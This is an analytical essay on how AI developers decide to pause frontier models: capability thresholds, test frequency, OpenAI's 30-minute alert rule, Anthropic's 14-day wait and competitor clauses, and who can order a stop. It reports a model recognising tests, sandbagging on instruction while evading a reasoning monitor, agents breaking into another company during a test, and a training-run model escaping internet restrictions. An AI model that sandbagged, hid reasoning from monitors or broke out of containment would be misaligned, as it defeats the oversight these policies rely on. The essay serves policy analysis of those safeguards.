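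The thresholds on those tests are rough. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and laboratory results. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI set "preliminarily" with advice from experts. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5, though this was only one of four tests, so the overall conclusion might not have changed. OpenAI reports nothing about the test that shows a score of 0.6 is dangerous and 0.5 is safe. For each of the other three tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult".

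Tests also stop being informative once models reach the top score. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because recent models had done this, and it thinks the same may have happened to two of its four tests for High biological capability. A full score shows that a model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but not how much higher. In terms of the inequalities above, *L* stays at the top of the test's scale, while *U* has no limit. If the top of the scale is below the danger level, a clause that requires a demonstrated capability may never apply, however dangerous the model becomes. A "cannot rule out" clause will apply to every model from then on, including harmless ones, until somebody writes a harder test. Both kinds of trigger therefore keep needing new tests, and OpenAI had to replace several of its own in this round.

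Another problem is that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* says that safety testers found Astra could do so around half the time. This doesn't mean Astra changed its answers, but a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so stay under the threshold for a pause.

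OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. When it instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra could hide its abilities when instructed to, but not whether it would do so without instructions.

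Under OpenAI's framework, the response to sandbagging is either to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to use "a conservative upper bound" on the results. In practice, the second option means judging the model by *U* instead of *L*. All the problems in this section are reasons to do that, because they make it harder to say what a model can't do. OpenAI also describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do with better prompting, more time or extra software, so it takes much more evidence to show that a capability is absent than to show that it is present.

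### How far below the danger level a trigger has to sit

Even a perfect test measures a model's capabilities only at the time of the test. If those capabilities are growing, the developer has to set the trigger low enough to catch the model before it becomes dangerous, and lower still if it tests less often.

Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months. Between two tests, the capability grows by a factor of

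- 2^(*t*/*d*).

If the capability of a developer's models doubles every four months and it tests them every six, capability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The developer might test on 1 January, find that its model is just below the trigger, and carry on. By 1 July its latest model could be 2.8 times as capable. If the trigger were set at the danger level itself, the developer could have had a dangerous model for almost six months without knowing. To avoid this, it has to set the trigger at no more than 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the danger level.

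| Time between tests | Growth between tests, if capability doubles every four months | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 84% |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 59% |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35% |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 12.5% |

These triggers leave no time to respond. If the company needs another two months to build safeguards and keeps training meanwhile, the trigger has to allow for eight months of growth instead of six. The capability could grow fourfold in that time, so the trigger has to come down to 25%.

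On the same assumptions, however, a model can reach a trigger as low as 35% as much as six months before it is dangerous, and the developer would have to stop or add safeguards for all of that time. More frequent testing lets the developer set the trigger higher and lose less time, but it may make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its original three-month rule.

Frameworks differ in what they schedule. METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of safety policies, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval for testing, while its current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. A law Anthropic has proposed would require a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.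 OpenAI ties its testing to events. It measures the capabilities it tracks "during each covered deployment", also tests models during development, and adds "periodic deeper dives" to check its faster methods.

Testing by event makes sense if new models arrive at irregular intervals. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A company that tested only every six months could have trained all three between tests, and one that tested only before public release might not have tested them even though its own staff were using them. It is probably safest to test every new model before staff use it, and again after a set time in case better software or prompting has made it more capable.

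The calculation also assumes smooth growth, which is optimistic. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, and measured each problem's length by the time it takes a person. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol can solve 3.6-minute problems half the time, while Astra can do the same with 30.9-minute problems, a more than eightfold jump from one model to the next. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate its result. Even if the true jump was only half that size, a 2.8-fold margin would have been too small.

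Most dangerous capabilities don't have a scale like this. It's hard to say what it would mean for a model to be 2.8 times as good at designing a virus, and a test score of 60% can't double. So developers can't apply the formula directly, but they can get a rough version of the same margin by choosing tests that are clearly easier than the dangerous task itself and treating success on those as the trigger. The need for a margin is also a reason to prefer "cannot rule out" when tests are infrequent, since that standard triggers a pause at a lower level of capability.

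### Stopping on an alarm

A developer can react to something a model has done without knowing how capable the model is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused some of its research work. It didn't need to decide first whether the agents' model had crossed a threshold, and it had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical.

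OpenAI has since made this kind of response a standing procedure, which it described on 18 August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to conclusively rule it a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

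If both limits are used up, a model could go on working for about an hour after the system first notices a problem, which may be a long time for a fast model with internet access. Still, as under a well-drafted implied pause, the default is to stop, and staff need a reason to continue. Stopping is also a much smaller decision than halting a model's development, since the teams only have to pause the activity that set off the alert. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, and the company can tolerate many of them. The monitoring itself takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

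A monitor can trigger a pause only if it detects the misbehaviour, and OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that detection depends heavily on the kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that could see all of the model's actions caught every successful attack. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor did far worse when Astra was instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. On a programming test, it caught less than half of the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI had also told Astra to evade detection. On questions about dangerous knowledge, it caught almost none. This is not surprising, since a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer, without the traces that a break-in leaves.

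So alarms work best for conspicuous acts, which may already have done some harm by the time anyone stops them. Alarms are a poor substitute for testing a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because the incident that triggered the alarm would be an attack. But they can catch a model whose abilities the developer has underestimated, as long as it does something visible while it is still contained.

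### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a pause that begins once the company has trained a model that advances the frontier, with no test or incident needed to trigger it. Anthropic will then wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at developing later ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to the blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The wait restricts only one use of the new model, so Anthropic can still train the next one with the help of older models.

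The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and he recommends that the law require a much longer one, of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

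A 14-day wait is a very loose speed limit, because there could still be 26 generations of models in a year if each had to wait that long before helping with the next. But the rule matters more as development gets faster. If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, its newest model is unavailable for this research about 8% of the time. The share rises to a third if a new model arrives every six weeks, which is not far from the rate at which Anthropic finished its three unreleased models, and to half if one arrives every four weeks. This happens without anyone having to notice that progress has sped up or agree on how much of it is "attributable to AI".

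The 14-day wait avoids most of the problems that make thresholds hard to apply. A model can't escape it by doing badly on a test, executives can't put it off by asking for more evidence, and researchers can plan around it because they know how long it will last. But the wait is the same length however dangerous the model is. A model that could automate most of the company's research becomes available on the fifteenth day, just like one that is slightly better than the last, regardless of what the staff have learned about it by then.

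Two weeks may also be too short to learn much. OpenAI first voiced its suspicion about Astra publicly on 7 August and took 25 days to reach a determination, 11 days longer than a two-week wait would have allowed. That determination concerned cyberattacks, not AI research, but the METR investigation suggests that a model's effect on research is, if anything, harder to measure.

The rule still leaves some room for judgement. Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier. It also has to decide when training has ended, which isn't obvious when a developer alternates reinforcement learning with tests until it is satisfied. Most importantly, it has to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, and training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as either. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, points out that Anthropic draws this line itself,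 and that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a log of the jobs that used the new model. A log would be fairly easy to add, because a company can record which model ran each job.

A developer could treat the 14 days as a minimum, which would keep most of the benefits of a fixed wait while allowing a longer one when there are signs of danger. The new model would stay out of capabilities research for at least two weeks, and longer if the tests were unfinished or their results couldn't rule out that it had reached a threshold. Similarly, before OpenAI's staff can use an Astra model widely for coding, the model has to pass alignment tests and then go through an initial period of restricted deployment.

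## Pauses that depend on what competitors do

The triggers described so far all concern the developer's own models. Some developers have also written a competitor clause, which lets them relax or drop a requirement because of what other developers do. Anthropic has gone furthest, because since February 2026 its only firm promises to delay a model have depended on how close its rivals are and how safely they work.

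### What Anthropic replaced in version 3.0

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment applied whatever other developers did, with an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

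Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general rule. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
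|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons, far worse than past catastrophes | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security | It doesn't say |
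| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automating research, including AI research | Security research, logs of all critical development work, and tests of the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive | It can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced |

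Under the old rule, Anthropic had to pause if it fell short of the required safeguards. Now it must say publicly whether it thinks it meets the industry recommendations, but it doesn't have to pause if it falls short of them. Anthropic also came to think that listing the controls future models would need was too rigid, so it now asks for a convincing argument instead.

Anthropic added some new obligations, mostly to publish things. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades publicly but calls "not hard commitments". In February, for example, it aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that matched all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, by the company's own assessment. According to EconoTimes'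 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the roadmap of 19 October adds a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. These goals may well speed up safety work, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

The other main addition is the regular Risk Report, which needs outside review in some cases. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), uses eight claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One claim is that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

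Anthropic must also use its Risk Reports to justify going ahead because of its competitors. To do so, it argues that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

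### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic put its remaining promises in Appendix A, under three headings.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

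**Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic will delay its own highly capable models if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument of that kind. The delay will last until, as far as Anthropic can tell, it has reduced risk at least as much as those competitors.

**General upleveling** applies if a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

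In this example, the invented company has adopted Appendix A and its model is highly capable. It crosses a threshold on 1 March and won't have its safeguards ready until 1 June.

| What the company knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| The nearest rival is a year behind | Delay until it can show the risk is contained, probably around 1 June |
| The nearest rival seems a year behind, but on 1 April it turns out to be a few weeks behind | Delay until 1 April |
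| Two rivals have similar models, and both are demonstrably safe | Delay until it matches them |
| Two rivals have similar models, and one of them is careless | No delay |
| It can't tell how far along or how safe its rivals are | No clear promise; it uses its best judgement |

Anthropic deliberately makes no promise to delay in the fourth case, when several companies have very powerful models and at least one is careless. It believes that a lone pause would do the least good there, though this is arguably the most dangerous of the five cases. The last case may be the most common, since companies keep unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information.

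The promise to match competitors no longer applies if even one of them is careless. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of showing that it is safe, the chance that all four do is about 41% (0.8⁴).

Anthropic also uses the term "highly capable" narrowly, for now applying it only to models that automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that could help terrorists build a new biological weapon but wasn't much use in AI research would trigger neither promise to delay. Anthropic would still have to follow its own plan for such a model, and it could choose to pause.

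Under Appendix A, Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead ends if a rival will soon develop a comparable or better model, even if no competitor has released one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* made this exception sound narrower by reporting that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

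### How later versions moved the threshold

Anthropic has not changed the core promises in Appendix A since February, but it has twice changed its definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) split this into two tests. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

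Doubling the speed of progress is a high bar, and making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily meet it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version on METR's list, made this test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but help from AI keeps it at the old pace. That could count as a doubling under version 3.1 but doesn't under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just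 continue. That is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but it means Anthropic's promises to delay apply to fewer situations than they did in April.

METR's November estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress at Anthropic has reached double speed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item checked by an editor, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The report doesn't show that a promise to delay has taken effect, because Anthropic also uses this threshold to decide when some Risk Reports need outside review.

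### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet several conditions:

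- It must judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

OpenAI's safeguards stay in force when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it can't confirm that anyone has behaved badly. Anthropic hasn't clearly promised to delay in the same situation, because it can't show that it is in the lead or that its rivals are safe. OpenAI's version is better for outsiders who want to rely on the commitment. OpenAI also has to tell the public when it uses the clause, although it judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

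The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that the developer with the weakest safeguards can set the minimum for everyone. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, because it would still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could do the same.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others took similar steps. It did not set specific conditions, as OpenAI did. Its later option of matching the security of similar models also ties its safeguards to what other developers do.

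Meta's threshold has a similar effect, at least in the version of its framework that METR quoted. Meta promises to stop developing models that enable a catastrophe in a way that nothing else does. If a competitor released a model that enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's model would no longer be unique and could fall below the threshold, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had changed.

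### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justified its rewrite by calling the problem one of collective action. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The risk to the world depends on what all AI developers do.
2. A developer that pauses to build safeguards falls behind.
3. Its less careful competitors keep training and releasing models.
4. The careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry, so the world may end up less safe than if it had carried on.

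The first step is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how long the pause lasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. On those figures, a company that paused for three months could lose its lead over an American rival, and one that paused for a year could also lose its lead over Chinese developers.

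A company can be overtaken without being ruined, though. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its six-week delay in November. This is some evidence that a company can afford a brief delay on its own, although share prices move for many reasons and six weeks is short.

In both February and July, Anthropic wrote that the situation in the third step "has not yet arisen". So it based the change on a forecast, without an example of one developer pausing alone and making the world more dangerous.

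The fourth step is the least certain. Amodei thinks Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. He thinks this works better for the company in front, which is a reason not to fall behind. But he also says that it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead "accelerates the field". A developer that pauses therefore keeps some of its influence, and may slow its competitors down by giving up the lead. thezvi similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to stay ahead, encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He considers even the "top" of its safety practices "woefully inadequate".

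### Two developers in invented numbers

If a careful developer and a careless one both carry on training powerful models, the careful developer's model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless developer's has a 6% chance. These probabilities are small enough to add, so the total risk is about 10%.

If the careful developer pauses to finish its safeguards, its own risk falls to 1%. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 7%. The pause backfires only if it makes the careless developer more dangerous by more than the 3 points saved, for example because there is less safety research to copy. In general, write *a* for the careful developer's risk if it carries on, *a′* for its risk if it pauses, and *e* for the risk that the pause adds elsewhere. The pause reduces the total when

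- *a* − *a′* > *e*.

In this example, the pause would be harmful only if the careless developer's risk rose from 6% to more than 9%. If the careful developer's risk were 10% without a pause, the careless one's would have to rise above 15%. But if the pause cut the careful developer's risk only from 2% to 1.5%, an increase from 6% to 6.6% would be enough to make the pause harmful. So in this model, the case against a unilateral pause is weakest when the careful developer's own AI system is very dangerous and the pause would fix it.

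This way of counting suits weapons and cyberattacks, because two dangerous models can each do harm. It suits runaway self-improvement less well, since there the first model to get that far might decide the outcome. If *p* is the chance that the careful developer gets there first, *a* is its risk and *b* is its rival's, the total risk is

- *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If each developer is equally likely to be first and the risks are the original 4% and 6%, the total risk without a pause is 5%. If the careful developer pauses, its risk again falls to 1%, but it becomes less likely to be first.

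| Chance of still being first after the pause | Total risk, compared with 5% without a pause |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 5.5% |

The conclusion reverses at a break-even point of 20%. A short pause that gives up a little of the lead makes the world safer, but a long one that gives up nearly all of it makes the world more dangerous. If the rival's risk is 12% instead of 6%, the break-even point rises to about 36%, so the careful developer can lose less of its lead before a pause increases the total risk. If the rival's risk is also 4%, a pause can't increase the total risk, because the rival getting there first adds none.

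Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for AI that automates research, the ability Anthropic uses to define "highly capable", than for weapons. That partly explains the design of Appendix A, but not why Anthropic also dropped the general promise for models whose main danger is weapons, where adding up the risks makes more sense.

Both models assume that the rival doesn't respond by pausing as well. In the first model, the total risk is 10% without a pause. Suppose a lone pause would raise the rival's risk to 10%, for a total of 11%, but if the rival also paused and improved its safeguards, its risk would fall to 2%, for a total of 3%. If the chance that the rival follows is *q*, the expected total is 11 − 8*q* percent, which is below 10% whenever *q* is more than 1 in 8. A company that believes in a Race to the Top should think there is some chance of this, because competitors that copy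 Anthropic's safeguards would probably copy its pauses at least sometimes.

These numbers show that a lone pause raises the risk only in some circumstances, mainly when the rival is much less careful, the pause is long, and the rival is unlikely to follow. They don't establish whether any real pause would help. A policy could require a pause unless the developer showed that those circumstances held. OpenAI's clause is closer to this than Anthropic's policy, which requires Anthropic to make the case for continuing in its Risk Reports but no longer requires it to stop if the case is weak.

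### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The best-known complaint is that Anthropic "importantly broke promises", as thezvi puts it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them has made trust and coordination harder, both among companies and with governments. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, given that it wasn't going to keep the promises.

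The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic and its staff had ever presented the policy as binding. The company's documents mostly support the critics. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in version 2.2 and had reaffirmed that commitment when it loosened its tests in October 2024. Even version 3.0 describes what the previous policy had "committed" Anthropic to do. A reader in 2025 would reasonably have concluded that the company would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

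On the other hand, Anthropic called the policy voluntary and now says it was always meant to be a living document. Anthropic also warned in the old footnote about competitors that it might lower its requirements in some cases. So a careful reader could have known that the commitment might change, and Anthropic gave notice before dropping it. Anthropic says it has used precautionary safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. If that is right, it withdrew the promise before having to act on it, rather than ignoring the promise once it applied.

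This doesn't fully answer the critics, because people may have relied on the promise when making decisions. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for "some responsible or positive practice". He doesn't say how many had the pause commitment in mind, and public documents can't show what staff told recruits in private. But anyone who joined because of the old promise has some reason to feel misled.

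Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the rewrite. According to thezvi's summary, he thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. The ASL-3 safeguards are evidence against that view. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build those safeguards, which it put in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will create the same pressure, but the old policy made safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, and the roadmap doesn't.

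Critics can also point out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when it was becoming more likely to matter. The company says that no single company may be able to achieve higher levels of safeguards. Its example is a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against the most capable attackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise that the safeguards will be ready, but a poor reason to drop the promise to stop without them, since a pause commitment is most useful when the safeguards can't be built in time. To justify dropping that promise, Anthropic also needs its argument against pausing while competitors continue.

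Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. An openly weaker commitment is probably better than one that looks strong but requires nothing.

Another worry is that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and weaker commitments could spread the same way. According to thezvi, some outsiders now ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had competitor clauses before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused those clauses.

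If every developer adopted Appendix A, they could end up either all careful or all careless. Suppose two equally advanced companies both have highly capable models. Each has promised to match the other if both can show that they are safe. If neither can, neither has promised to delay, and the clause doesn't oblige either to go first. Anthropic hopes that companies will invest in visible safety measures and so reach the better outcome. One company would still have to take the first step voluntarily, and a unilateral commitment was roughly meant to ensure that one did.

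The last objection is that Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is highly capable, whether the company has a lead and whether its competitors are safe, and they have a commercial interest in the answers. In another post in the same series, thezvi calls flexibility the "fundamental design principle" of version 3.0, though he still expects the policy to influence the company somewhat.

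Anthropic addresses this mainly through disclosure. Besides producing Risk Reports, it lets staff read the reasoning and report violations anonymously. However, fewer employees may now see the fully unredacted reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to share them with at least 200 employees. Before that, it had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. It says some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

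The extra approval for marginal risk analysis also has a gap, because the board and the trust have to approve a report only if competitors played a major role in the decision to go ahead. Executives who wanted to avoid that vote could give other reasons. Anthropic agrees that self-assessment isn't the best arrangement. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. If one body judged all the leading developers, a careful company would have much less reason to fear pausing alone.

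## Who orders a stop, how it is carried out and how work resumes

Once the conditions for a pause are met, someone inside the company has to say so, stop the work and later allow it to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly who makes the final decisions about a dangerous model, but much less about who can halt a training run in an emergency, or how quickly.

### Who decides at OpenAI

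Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) decides, and the board can overrule that decision.

The advisory group has little independent power. Leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs to make. OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. The people who study the risk most closely can therefore recommend a pause but can't impose one. They make the final decision only on whether the framework covers a particular model, when that is unclear.

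OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This makes sense for an ordinary launch but works badly when a model has just done something unexpected, because staff don't yet know how narrow the problem is.

The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership. But OpenAI sets no deadline for telling the committee that a model has crossed a threshold or that a run has stopped, so the board may not know about a decision it could reverse. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI publishes results for "major deployments", but the framework does not require it to announce a pause in training.

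OpenAI has a fast track for emergencies. The advisory group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates with leadership "for immediate reaction as needed". OpenAI sets no time limit for this process and doesn't say who may halt a run in the meantime.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic gives more power to a single safety official. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions about developing and deploying models and decides how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment in each Risk Report is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if they disagree. The officer is an employee and would probably find it hard to hold out for long against the chief executive.

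Once the two executives have approved a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when competitors' behaviour plays a major role in the case for continuing. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but Anthropic hasn't given it the power to stop a training run.

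An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused can report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may tell the public. Reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. These are good protections, but they apply only to breaches, and an executive who considers a pause and rejects it has usually followed the policy.

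| | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report, with comments from other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board | Nobody named, though the board and trust must approve some reports |
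| Who must hear of it | The board's committee has "visibility", with no deadline | The board and trust, promptly after approval |
| Who can order an emergency stop | Nobody named | Nobody named |

A board can normally overrule its chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't say so, and engineers at both companies can presumably stop a run when something goes wrong. But if the company hasn't said who has the authority to stop a run, an engineer who stops an expensive one on a suspicion takes a personal risk, while one who lets it continue can say that nobody told them to stop it.

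Google DeepMind names several bodies to approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, but it doesn't make clear which of them must agree. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three councils will approve the response, with the last two joined by "and/or".

### The 30-minute rule

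In August 2026, OpenAI partly filled this gap with its 30-minute rule. The company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The teams don't need the advisory group or the chief executive to agree first.

The monitoring behind the rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to any use of Astra with tools. It doesn't cover pre-training, which is reasonable because a model that is only learning to predict text can't break into anything.

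Fortune describes the pause rule in firmer terms than OpenAI's own post does. Its article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the procedures require the teams to "immediately pause" the run. OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to" pause, and describes the arrangement as its "current implementation".

OpenAI hasn't said publicly which of the three teams decides if they disagree. This matters because the research team usually wants its run to continue. Suppose each team, judging independently, recognises a real breach 80% of the time and mistakes a harmless alert for a breach 10% of the time.

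| Who has to agree before the run stops | Chance of stopping a real breach | Chance of stopping a harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 99% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

If a needless stop wastes an hour or two of computing and a missed breach could reach another company's network, the first line is the best of these. If any one team could stop the run, nobody would have to wait for a colleague to act first.

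### The alert of 20 September

About a month after OpenAI published the rule, a model in a training run reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

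The run then continued for about two and a half hours. In its incident report, cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI explained that the run hadn't stopped automatically "as expected". Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and somebody eventually stopped it by hand. These times add up to at most about 2 hours and 48 minutes from the breach to the stop.

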